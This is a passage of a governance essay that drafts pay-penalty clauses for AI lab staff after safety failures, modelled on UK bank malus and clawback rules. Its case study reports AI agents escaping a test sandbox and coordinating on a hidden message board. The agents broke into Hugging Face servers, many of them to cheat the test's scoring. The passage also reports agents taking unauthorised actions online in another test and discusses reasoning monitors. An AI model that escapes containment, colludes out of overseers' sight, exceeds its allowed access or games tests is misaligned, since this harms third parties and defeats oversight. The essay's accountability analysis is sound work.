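In a paper described by Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter make a broader argument against giving power over a company to people with no stake in it. They argue that the "guardians" of OpenAI's mission harmed both investors and the mission when they dismissed Altman in 2023. Altman returned, while the directors and many of the researchers who cared most about safety left. Fried and Reiter also doubt that OpenAI's present directors are more tightly constrained than those of 2023 were.

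A pay panel could make a similar mistake by penalising someone the staff would quit to follow. But it would have far less power than the board had. It couldn't dismiss a chief executive or stop a launch, and the policy would cap what anyone could lose. Narrow powers make a bad ruling less damaging and give staff and investors less reason to revolt.

### Dividing the work

The best arrangement for serious cases is probably an outside investigator, an outside panel that rules on responsibility, and a compensation committee that sets the sum. That would be too expensive for small cases, which the committee can handle itself. The clauses below are the author's draft, and their numbers are only suggestions.

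24. In any case about an executive or a serious event under 1(c) or 1(d), an investigator from outside the company must find the facts. The audit committee appoints the investigator, who may see any record and interview any employee. Safety staff give evidence but do not vote.
25. In those cases, a panel of three outsiders rules on whether the event happened and who was at fault. The compensation committee sets the sum within the limits of this policy, and may not reverse the panel's ruling. Earlier clauses on how the committee judges fault apply to the panel too.
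26. The trust or foundation that elects most of the board appoints the panel, for one term of four years. If there is no such body, the independent directors do so. Panel members may not own shares in the company or its competitors.
27. Nobody may help decide a case if they approved the decision under review, could have blocked it, or report to someone who did.
28. Criticising the company, or refusing to sign an exit agreement, is never a ground for a pay penalty. The company may not take vested pay without a ruling from the panel, and may not exclude anyone from a share sale as a punishment.

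At Anthropic, the board and the trustees would have to agree that choosing a panel is part of the trust's role. At OpenAI, the foundation could leave the choice to the two directors who don't sit on the company's board.

| Candidate | Find the facts | Rule on responsibility | Set the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | As a witness only | No | No |
| Head of safety | As a witness only | No | No |
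| Safety team | As witnesses, and to explain the tests | No | No |
| Compensation committee | In minor cases, with help from internal audit | In minor cases | Yes |
| Board safety committee | Can advise the investigator, if it did not review the launch | No | Can advise on how serious the failure was |
| Controlling trust or foundation | No | No, but appoints the panel | No, but can object to a penalty for an executive |
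| Outside panel or arbitrator | Can ask the investigator for more evidence | Yes, in serious cases | No |
| Regulator | Yes, where the law allows | Only for breaches of the law | Only its own fines |

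## Running a case from first report to final decision

Once a lab has chosen who will judge a pay case, it needs to tell them what to do when the first report arrives. British supervisors expect banks to have a written procedure for this, and the guidance on the PRA Rulebook covers eight of the eleven steps below. The author added the other three. The last column applies the division of work proposed in the previous section to a serious case.

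| Step | In the British guidance? | Who would do it at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the event | Yes, as part of reporting and escalation | Head of safety |
| 2. Freeze vesting | Yes | Compensation committee |
| 3. Preserve records | Added | Internal audit, until the investigator starts |
| 4. Find the root causes | Yes | Outside investigator |
| 5. Review who was accountable | Yes | Outside investigator |
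| 6. Hear the people concerned | Yes | Panel |
| 7. Rule on responsibility | Yes | Panel |
| 8. Set the amount | Yes | Compensation committee |
| 9. Give written reasons | Yes | Panel and committee |
| 10. Allow an appeal | Added | An arbitrator new to the case |
| 11. Disclose the result | Added | Board |

### Logging, freezing and preserving

The log entry should record what happened, who noticed it and when, without accusing anyone. Under the FCA's *General guidance on the application of ex-post risk adjustment to variable remuneration* (2023), banks should start considering whether to adjust pay as soon as they identify an event. At a lab, a team might discuss a problem for weeks before anyone logs it, perhaps hoping to fix it first. An auditor can detect the delay by comparing the date of the entry with that of the first message about the problem.

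Under the guidance on the PRA Rulebook, the bank should then freeze the vesting of all awards to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a pay cut. The freeze lasts until the bank has made its decision and told the employee. Without it, a slow inquiry shrinks the penalty. For example, a hypothetical manager has $2 million of shares that vest in equal quarterly instalments over two years. If an inquiry lasts nine months, $750,000 vests before it ends, and a 22.5% cut to the rest takes $281,250 instead of $450,000.

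The PRA and FCA relied partly on freezing when they shortened the minimum deferral period for senior bankers to four years in 2025. The PRA had found that 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision that caused them, but less than half within three. So more than a fifth came to light in the fourth year, when as little as a quarter of the deferred pay may still be unvested.

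Barclays froze all the unvested awards of its former chief executive, Jes Staley, in February 2022, while British regulators investigated his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Spezzati and Capel, 2022). Banking Dive counted 11.2 million shares, then worth about $32 million. A year later the awards were still frozen, including some that might otherwise have vested, according to Barclays' *Annual Report 2022* (2023). The bank made its decision in October 2023, after the FCA had set out its findings. It announced in *Remuneration decisions in respect of Jes Staley* (2023) that he would lose his 2021 bonus and a number of other awards, including some with a face value of £14.3 million.

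The freeze worked, because the bank still held the shares even though some vesting dates passed during the inquiry. But the decision took 20 months, and Barclays had said at the start that it expected to wait for the official proceedings to end. The FCA's *The 2017/18 Remuneration Round* (2017) had already criticised banks for relying too heavily on its enforcement investigations. It explained that a regulator's decision not to act doesn't show that someone has earned their bonus. Waiting makes sense only if the regulator can obtain evidence that the company can't.

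The lab can make the wait easier for someone who did nothing wrong. The British guidance lets a bank release any amount it is certain it won't need, so if the worst possible finding would cost an engineer half of their unvested shares, the lab can let the other half vest on time. If the panel clears the engineer, the lab could also make up any fall in the share price during the freeze, and it could promise this in advance.

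A freeze reveals the inquiry, so the lab should preserve the records first, even if only an hour earlier. It should suspend the automatic deletion of messages and copy the security logs. It should also keep the exact model version and the test and safeguard settings, so that the investigator can repeat the test. The sign of trouble is a gap in the records, such as a chat channel with no messages from the day of the incident or logs that expired a week before anyone asked for them.

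### Finding the causes and the people responsible

A root-cause analysis explains why the failure was possible, and an accountability review identifies whose job it was to prevent it. The PRA and FCA let each bank decide which incidents are serious enough for an accountability review. A lab with that freedom might decide that very few incidents qualify, so its policy should require a review for every serious event. If the lab runs a separate learning inquiry, the investigator can use the inquiry's test results but not its interviews.

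Company lawyers have a legitimate reason to edit a root-cause report, since a court might later use it against the company, but their edits can easily remove what the panel needs. For example, a first draft might say that the product lead switched off a filter at 4 p.m. to meet the launch time, while the final version says that "a filter was inactive for part of the launch". Other signs of heavy editing are recommendations that don't correspond to any finding and a timeline that omits the hours before the decision. The investigator should keep every draft and give the panel a version that the lawyers haven't changed. The lawyers can put their advice in a separate document.

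The accountability review can fail because nobody was clearly in charge. In its 2017 letter, the FCA reported that some banks had not clearly allocated responsibility for their systems and processes. When a system or process failed, some banks struggled to work out whose pay to cut. A lab has the same problem if its review blames a committee, "the process" or someone who left last year. The map of responsibilities in clause 18 is meant to prevent this. The review should also cover the managers and control staff whom clause 14 requires the committee to consider.

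### The hearing

The British guidance requires banks to let people under investigation put their case, but gives no details. The PRA Rulebook is more specific about former employees whose new bank has replaced their lost pay. Before the old bank decides that it would have cut that pay, it must send the person its proposed decision with reasons, let them respond and consider their response. Someone who loses money because the bank didn't do this fairly can sue.

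It is sensible to send employees a proposed decision before the hearing, because they can't answer a case they haven't seen. But a committee that has already written down a sum may treat the hearing as a formality. Evidence of this might be a press release written before the hearing that includes the sum, or a final decision that matches the draft word for word even though the employee produced new documents.

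A lab can reduce this danger by telling the employee what they are accused of and sending them the evidence, without naming a sum. Nobody should discuss money until the panel has ruled, and the ruling should answer the employee's main points. Barclays separated the two stages in an earlier case about Staley's conduct towards a whistleblower. The board announced its conclusions in April 2017 and cut his pay only after considering the regulators' findings, according to Financial Planning Today's *Barclays CEO package cut by £500k after whistleblowing fine*.

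### How sure the panel should be

Clause 1 opens a case on "reasonable evidence", which is also enough for malus or clawback under the PRA Rulebook. That standard seems too weak to justify taking most of what someone owns. If a panel penalised ten people after finding a 60% chance of fault in each case, and its estimates were accurate, about four of them would have done nothing wrong.

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the person was at fault, *C* the harm of penalising someone innocent, and *G* the harm of sparing someone guilty. A penalty does less expected harm than sparing the person if (1 − *p*)*C* is smaller than *pG*, which means:

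*p* > *C*/(*C* + *G*)

If penalising an innocent person is as bad as clearing a guilty one, the panel needs to be more than 50% sure of guilt, which is the usual standard in civil courts. If it is three times as bad, the panel needs to be more than 75% sure.

As the penalty grows, the harm of penalizing an innocent person (*C*) probably rises faster than the benefit of deterrence (*G*). An innocent engineer can absorb the loss of 5% of their shares, but might have to sell their house if they lost all of them. If losing half is already enough to make colleagues careful, taking the rest adds little deterrence.

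Requiring more proof for larger penalties raises two objections. The first is that the largest penalties are for the worst failures, where letting a guilty person off is most dangerous. That is true, but a lab can protect itself by taking the person off launch decisions, which requires much less proof than taking their shares. The second is that executives would benefit most, because they have the largest awards and may put little in writing. The lab can avoid this by basing the standard on the fraction of pay at stake instead of the dollar amount.

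Because the panel rules before the committee sets the penalty, the panel should state how strong the evidence is. If it finds that fault is more likely than not, the committee could cut up to a quarter of the person's unvested pay. A larger cut, or any clawback, would require clear and convincing evidence. The committee shouldn't scale the penalty to the panel's confidence, such as by imposing 60% of it when the panel is 60% sure, because that would penalize people at fault too little and still penalize people who did nothing wrong.

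### What the amount should depend on

The guidance on the PRA Rulebook lists nine factors for setting the amount. Four suit a lab without changes: damage to the company's reputation, the effect on its relationships with groups such as customers and regulators, how long the event lasted and whether costs are still growing, and non-financial effects such as disruption to services. The other five mostly measure money and could all be close to zero after a safety failure that nobody exploited. The replacements in the table are the author's own.

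| British factor | Replacement for a failure that caused no loss |
|---|---|
| Fines and other regulatory costs | Whether the lab broke a law, a public promise or only an internal rule |
| Direct and indirect financial losses | The worst harm the failure could realistically have caused, and how likely it was |
| Effect on profit | The time or revenue the lab gained from the lapse |
| Harm to customers, such as the number of mis-sold policies | How many people and systems had access to the unsafe model |
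| Cost of compensating customers | The work needed to make the model safe, such as retesting or withdrawing it |

The worst realistic harm is the most important of these and the easiest to exaggerate, since almost any lapse can end in catastrophe if enough other things go wrong. The committee should ask how many other safeguards would have had to fail for that harm to occur. The gain from the lapse matters because the FCA expects banks to ensure that nobody profits from the event. A team that launched on time by skipping a test should lose its launch bonus before the committee considers any further penalty.

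For a person with a high degree of responsibility in a high-impact case, the FCA sets the starting point for a pay cut at "up to 100%", with smaller cuts for less serious cases. British supervisors provide no formula for calculating the amount. The FCA's *The 2015/16 Remuneration Round* (2015) reviewed 154 events at 20 large firms and found that about 400 people had lost pay individually. Cuts of 100% were common for those directly involved in misconduct.

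But the banks have often struggled to explain the amounts they cut. The FCA's *Remuneration at firms* (2018) reported that the size of a cut did not always match the seriousness of the misconduct, and that some banks found it hard to justify amounts they had set at their discretion. The FCA (2020) later found that some banks were slow to finish investigations and couldn't show how a cut related to what they knew about the person's conduct.

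### A worked calculation

A lab could make its reasoning easier to check by multiplying three numbers:

penalty = unvested pay × severity rate × responsibility share × mitigation factor

In this invented case, a product manager with $2 million of unvested shares gives 400 outside testers access to a model while a required biology filter is off. An audit finds this after 12 days, and nobody has misused the model. The committee sets the severity rate at 50%, because the filter guarded against a grave danger but other monitoring would probably have caught a serious attempt. The panel sets her responsibility share at 0.6, because she made the decision but an executive had refused her request for two more days. The committee sets the mitigation factor at 0.75 because she told the investigator everything at the first interview.

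The penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 22.5% of her unvested pay, or $450,000.

The severity rate describes the event, so it should be the same for everyone involved. The responsibility shares don't have to add up to one. If they did, a manager could reduce their own penalty by persuading more colleagues to sign the approval. The executive who refused the extra time might have a share of 0.5 without reducing the manager's.

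The formula's numbers look more precise than they are. With a severity rate of 60%, a responsibility share of 0.7 and a mitigation factor of 0.85, the penalty would be 35.7%, or $714,000. Each judgement has risen by only 0.1, but the penalty has risen by more than half and would now require clear and convincing evidence. A committee that had already decided how much to take could choose numbers that produce that amount.

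To make that harder, the committee should set the severity rate before it sees the accountability review, and the panel should set responsibility shares without knowing how much anyone owns. The lab should also keep a list of past cases with their numbers. The FCA expects banks to be consistent and able to explain why cuts differ between incidents or people.

### Fixing the sum or the fraction

If the manager's shares rise in value by half before they vest, 22.5% of them will be worth $675,000. The committee therefore has to decide whether to take $450,000 or 22.5% of the shares.

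| Share price before vesting | Value of the award | Cost if the fraction is fixed | Cost if the sum is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $1 million | $225,000 | $450,000, or 45% of the award |
| Stays the same | $2 million | $450,000 | $450,000, or 22.5% |
| Rises by half | $3 million | $675,000 | $450,000, or 15% |

A fixed sum keeps the penalty at what the committee thought the lapse deserved. At a fast-growing lab, shares could rise tenfold, turning a $450,000 penalty set in shares into a $4.5 million one. But if the price fell by 80%, the whole award would be worth $400,000 and couldn't cover the fixed sum.

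A fixed fraction is simpler, because the lab can cancel the shares on the day of the decision and close the case. The manager's remaining shares then rise and fall in value just as the cancelled ones would have. This approach also fits Britain's PRA Rulebook, which says that share awards should allow a bank to reduce the number of shares. For unvested shares, a lab should probably fix the fraction and state its dollar value that day in the decision. If the lab claws back shares that the employee has already sold, it could take the same fraction of the sale price.

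### Reasons, appeal and disclosure

Under the British guidance, the bank must tell each affected employee in writing how much they are losing and why. A bank can easily avoid this when the penalty is a cut to the current year's bonus, because the employee may see only that the bonus is lower than they hoped. The FCA's *The 2016/17 Remuneration Round* (2016) found this kind of cut insufficiently transparent at "a significant minority of firms". The guidance expects a bank to record what it would have paid before the cut, and a lab should also show that figure to the employee.

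The guidance includes no appeal. A lab should add one because the sums are large and even a careful panel will make mistakes. An arbitrator who had no part in the case could consider new evidence and claims that the procedure was unfair or the amount excessive. The arbitrator should not be able to increase the penalty, or people with good arguments might be afraid to appeal. An appeal to the full board would be much less useful, since the executives' colleagues would make the final decision.

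The guidance also doesn't require banks to publish the result, although the FCA expects them to explain collective cuts to staff as a group. A lab should name any executive it penalises, as Barclays did. For other staff, it could publish the number of cases each year, the kinds of event and the total pay taken. It should also publish how many events it logged, because otherwise a case would disappear from the figures if the lab let someone resign with part of their shares under a confidential settlement.

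### How a penalty can be undone

The easiest way to undo a penalty is to give the person a larger grant the next year. The manager who lost $450,000 might receive $500,000 in new shares a few months later because a rival has offered her a job. The FCA has banks apply the penalty after every other decision about the award so that no later adjustment can cancel it, but this protects only the current award. For two years after a penalty, the committee should therefore compare the person's new grants with those of colleagues in similar jobs and explain any that are unusually large.

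A rival can also replace what the person lost. The PRA Rulebook strictly limits these buy-outs at banks. The new bank may pay no more than the unvested amount shown on a statement from the old bank. The old bank must provide that statement within 14 working days of the employee's request. The replacement can vest no faster than the original. Under the guidance, the new bank should also apply any cuts the old bank later makes, without questioning them.

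No rule stops an AI lab from compensating a new hire for pay forfeited at another lab, and this is probably the largest gap in any policy that a single lab can write. An engineer under investigation could resign, forfeit the frozen shares and receive the same value from a competitor before the panel decides. The lab should finish the case anyway, because it may still be able to claw back vested shares. Labs could agree to honour each other's penalties, but competitors that coordinate on pay risk breaking competition law, so legislators might have to create the rule.

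Insurance against losing deferred pay would weaken the penalty. If an engineer had a 1% chance of losing $450,000 in a year, an insurer could cover the risk for a little over $4,500. The PRA Rulebook requires bank staff to promise not to use insurance or personal hedging to undermine the purpose of their pay terms, and banks to have effective ways of checking that they comply. One example in the guidance is a contract in which someone else pays the employee an amount linked to the cut in their pay.

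An employee can also hedge against the share price by agreeing today to sell unvested shares later at a fixed price. The employee then no longer loses money if a safety disaster lowers the share price, but still has to deliver the shares to the buyer if the lab cancels them. This hedge therefore removes the incentive that comes from owning shares without softening malus. A lab should ban both, and ask staff each year to confirm that they have no such contracts.

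### Clauses for the policy

The following clauses are again the author's draft, and their numbers are only suggestions.

29. When the company logs an event under clause 1, it must preserve the related records that day. The committee must then freeze the vesting of any pay that a penalty could reach, until it has told the employee its decision.
30. Before ruling on fault, the panel, or the committee in a minor case, must show the employee the evidence and hear their answer. Nobody may propose an amount before the ruling.
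31. A finding that fault is more likely than not allows a penalty of up to 25% of the employee's unvested pay. A larger penalty, or any clawback, requires clear and convincing evidence. This clause does not apply to the automatic cut in clause 6.
32. The committee must express a penalty on unvested shares as a fraction of those shares. It must give the employee the severity rate, responsibility share and mitigation factor in writing, with reasons for each.
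33. The employee may appeal within 20 working days to an arbitrator who had no part in the case. The arbitrator may reduce or cancel the penalty but may not increase it.
34. The company may not compensate anyone for a penalty, whether by a new grant, a payment or insurance. Employees may not insure against a penalty or hedge their unvested shares.
35. Each year the company must publish the number of events logged, the number of cases decided and the total amount taken. It must name any executive who received a penalty.

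## A worked case: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a detailed account that includes several warnings its staff had seen beforehand, which makes the incident a good test of the draft policy. This exercise makes no finding about any person.

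### The decisions OpenAI has described

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software the environment depended on. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had never meant to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells.

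| Date | What OpenAI has disclosed | What a panel would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | Whom the team told |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Who could have stopped it, and what they knew |
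| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal system, and took it offline | Whether anyone connected this with the June alert |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | Who approved the restart, and on what information |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and began stopping the tests | Why nothing raised the alarm during the break-in of 11 to 13 July |

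Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI conceded in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post from the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". "Should" sounds more like an admission of fault, but both statements are about the company and depend on hindsight, which a panel must set aside under clause 11. Neither shows that a particular person was careless given what they knew at the time.

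### The outside inquiry

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

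The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The alert of 27 June fell within the period covered, but none of the questions concerned what staff did about it.

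OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. They stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. That is reassuring about the seven questions they investigated, but not about questions they didn't ask. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A pay panel shouldn't have to weigh what it writes against the risk that companies will stop inviting outsiders in.

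The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

A panel could learn a lot about the agents from this inquiry, but almost nothing about the people. OpenAI's own report has the same gap. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the report for not including any employee's reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report also leaves out the exact instructions researchers gave the agents.

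Besides the questions in the table, neither report explains who decided which tests to monitor. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI may have deliberately left the evaluations out because of cost, or nobody may have thought to include them. A panel would treat those two explanations differently.

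A regulator might get further. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

### Which triggers apply

The incident trigger in clause 1(c) clearly applies, because the models reached systems that OpenAI had not allowed them to reach. The same wording makes the disallowed internet access in late May an event, although it hurt nobody. A lab with this policy would have had to log that access at the time. The head of safety should therefore have known about it a month before the June alert, and the log entry might have done more good than any later penalty.

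Clause 1(e), the trigger for failing to escalate, may also apply. OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of trouble. The leaders who handled the outage of 5 July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But the clause applies only to someone who knew of a listed event and did not tell the head of safety within two working days. The public record doesn't show who told whom.

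It is harder to tell whether OpenAI breached its safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Fortune reported that OpenAI had also promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified those safeguards. If the research model was Critical, testing it in an environment it could escape from was probably a breach.

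A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Several AI safety experts told Fortune that the research model appeared to qualify. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought it did on a plain reading, but accepted that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for argument because the flaws the agents used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the level.

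The second condition fits the facts better. OpenAI concluded that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and no human was directing them. In its defence, OpenAI could argue that the framework covers what a model can do, whereas here hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries. It could also point out that the agents had started with login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The first argument is fairly weak, because neither condition limits how many copies of a model may work together, and anyone who stole the model could also run hundreds of copies.

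OpenAI's later statements don't settle the matter, because none of them contains a ruling on the research model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a different model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, called Astra the first model the company was designating as Critical, which implies that the research model never received that label. In an update to its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) had promised to take its completed review to its internal advisory group and its Safety and Security Committee, under the framework.

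OpenAI's actions were more cautious than its statements. It stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It also paused one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It later released Astra with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes. The company plans to revise the framework, but under clause 3 a panel would have to apply the version in force in July.

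The verdict on the Critical level is therefore disputed. A panel could look for an assessment of the research model from before July, but it might find none, because ExploitGym was one of the tests that would have shown how capable the model was. That would excuse staff for not knowing the level, but not for a weak test environment, since such tests are run to find out whether a model is dangerous.

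The older dispute about safeguards at the High level has also become harder for OpenAI. In February it argued that only models that could work independently over long periods needed protections against misalignment. Johnson pointed out that the agents behind the break-in clearly could. OpenAI might still reply that a test is not the large-scale internal use the rule covers. The committee could open a case without resolving either argument, because clause 1(c) is enough.

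### The judgement of 27 June

By Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool had detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face.

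The on-call staff have a good defence. Scanning a network is normal behaviour in a hacking test, so the alert could easily have suggested that the test was working. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so the responders had no earlier example to learn from. They gave advice, but they may not have had the power to stop the run, and somebody else may have made the decision. OpenAI is now clarifying who may stop a run and building tools to halt evaluations quickly, which suggests that the rules and tools in June were inadequate.

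The case against them is that they knew more than was in the alert. Agents that should have been working alone were exchanging messages and moving through a network that should have been closed to them. Neither was part of the test. Pausing one evaluation is also a small disruption compared with letting hacking agents loose, and under clause 13 it is a fault to ignore a serious danger that could have been prevented by a precaution that causes little disruption.

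OpenAI has not published the facts needed to judge whether the danger looked serious that day. If the responders knew what the other team had seen in late May, this was the second sighting in about a month and much harder to dismiss. How far they investigated also matters. Agents had taken control of the internal service the day before, but OpenAI describes finding evidence of this only on 5 July. If the same people had dealt with dozens of harmless alerts from hacking tests that month, their advice would be easier to understand.

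One responder can't easily make this decision well. To use invented figures, suppose a lab gets 50 such alerts a year, each pause costs $100,000 in lost time, and a break-in would cost $100 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.1%, but nobody on call can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk. A manager who looks at the whole year can see that pausing every time would cost $5 million, which is worth paying if it prevents one break-in every 20 years.

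The lab should therefore have a standing rule, and senior staff are responsible for writing it. OpenAI now has one. After the most severe alerts, on-call teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Because that rule didn't exist in June, a panel couldn't hold anyone to it for what they did then, but the panel could ask why a company running hacking tests with safeguards switched off had no such rule.

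Stopping the run might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in early July, which wiped the message board, and agents in the new tests were back on the internet by 8 July. Whether the responders reported their discovery may matter more. If they told the head of safety by Tuesday 30 June, they met the deadline in clause 1(e), even if their advice was wrong, and the panel should ask why the warning had no effect. If they told nobody, OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July without information that one of its own teams had.

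The blind review in clause 11 would be difficult here because most people in the field would now recognise a story about agents with a message board, and hindsight would bias their answers. The lab could disguise the file by describing some other forbidden contact between agents. If most reviewers would also have let the run continue, the advice was probably not careless. The published facts are enough to open a case about the advice, but not to decide it.

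### Three ways to run the case

For fault-based penalties under clauses 7 and 14, the panel would consider the team that saw the internet access in May, the June responders, the leaders who handled the July outage and whoever approved the restart. It would also consider whoever decided which tests to monitor, and the managers of all these people. To penalize any of them, it would have to show that the person was careless given what they knew at the time.

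The restart deserves at least as much attention as the June advice. OpenAI found a serious compromise on 5 July and took the system offline, so somebody had to decide that the repairs were good enough to restart it two days later. That person probably had more authority and more time than someone on call at a weekend.

Many of the people under examination are being examined because they noticed something. If they lost pay while colleagues who never checked a log kept theirs, the next team would have a reason to look less closely or write less down. This is the main danger for reporting, and the panel can reduce it by counting a prompt, clear record in a person's favour. A frightened responder might also stop every run, but that mistake is much less harmful.

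Clause 6, the no-fault cut for executives, would apply to the chief executive and any other executive who could have paid for better safeguards. The panel would only have to establish that the event happened, that it was serious, and which executives had that power, which it could probably do within weeks. A hypothetical executive with $20 million of shares due to vest in the next year would lose $2 million. The clause also mentions executives who could have delayed "the launch", but this was a test with no launch, so the clause should cover tests as well.

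Ordinary staff would lose nothing under this approach, so they could speak freely. Executives would have a reason to play down an early warning like the one in May, since calling it serious would cost them money, so someone outside their control has to set the severity level. By late July, the incident would have been hard to hide, because Hugging Face had already announced it and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.

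**A shared cut to the bonus pool.** This would reduce bonuses for everyone in the research and security teams, or the whole company, and the committee would only have to prove that the event happened. One argument for it is that several teams each held part of the information and nobody seems to have put it together. But most of those who lost money would probably never have heard of the test, and anyone who reported disallowed internet access would know that the report could cost their colleagues part of their bonuses.

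Clause 16 allows a collective cut only for a team of 20 people or fewer in which careless practice was common. One piece of advice on a Saturday isn't enough to show that, so the draft policy would allow no collective cut unless the inquiry found that the team habitually ignored alerts.

| Approach | Who would be considered | What the panel must establish | Likely effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
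| Fault-based | Staff at each decision point, and their managers | Carelessness, given what the person knew | Some discouragement, unless good records count in people's favour |
| No-fault for executives | Chief executive, and executives who could have paid for better safeguards | A serious event, and who had the power | Little effect on staff, but executives may play down early warnings |
| Shared pool cut | Whole teams or the whole company | The event, or common carelessness under clause 16 | Strong discouragement, because one report costs many colleagues |

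The draft policy would combine the first two. The executives' pay cut could come quickly, while the panel could take longer to review the restart, the gaps in monitoring and the June advice.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* cites a report in The Verge that a wider industry review had found these episodes and others involving OpenAI's models. According to that report, the episodes were not necessarily alike in severity or in how they happened.

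The policy would open a case for each of them, because clause 1(c) depends on what the model reached, not on how much damage it did. The penalties could differ a great deal. A lab that had no warning its model would hack something, and that stopped the test within the hour, would be less to blame than one that had seen signs of trouble six weeks earlier. A panel would need Anthropic's and Meta's logs to determine whether either description fits them.

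In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on another test, a cybersecurity evaluation that it had run 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to the security company Arctic Wolf's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Really Tells Us* (2026). Almost all of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Read literally, the draft's clause 6 could cut Anthropic executives' pay if the event was serious, even though the institute had designed and run the test. The automatic cut should apply only where the lab controlled the environment. Anthropic's staff could still be at fault if they had known of this behaviour and not warned the institute.

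Axios did not mention a similar disclosure by Google. The same clauses would apply if Google made one, but a lab can report only what it has looked for. If every serious incident a lab discovers triggers an automatic cut, executives at a lab that reviews its old tests thoroughly will lose more than those at a lab that doesn't. The policy should therefore also require such reviews and treat failure to do them as an event.

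We found no mention of a pay penalty for the incident in OpenAI's accounts of it or in news coverage. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, but it told NPR that this was for mishandling sensitive information. The company says its response to the break-in came at great cost and delayed its research, but it has not said whether any executive bore part of that cost.
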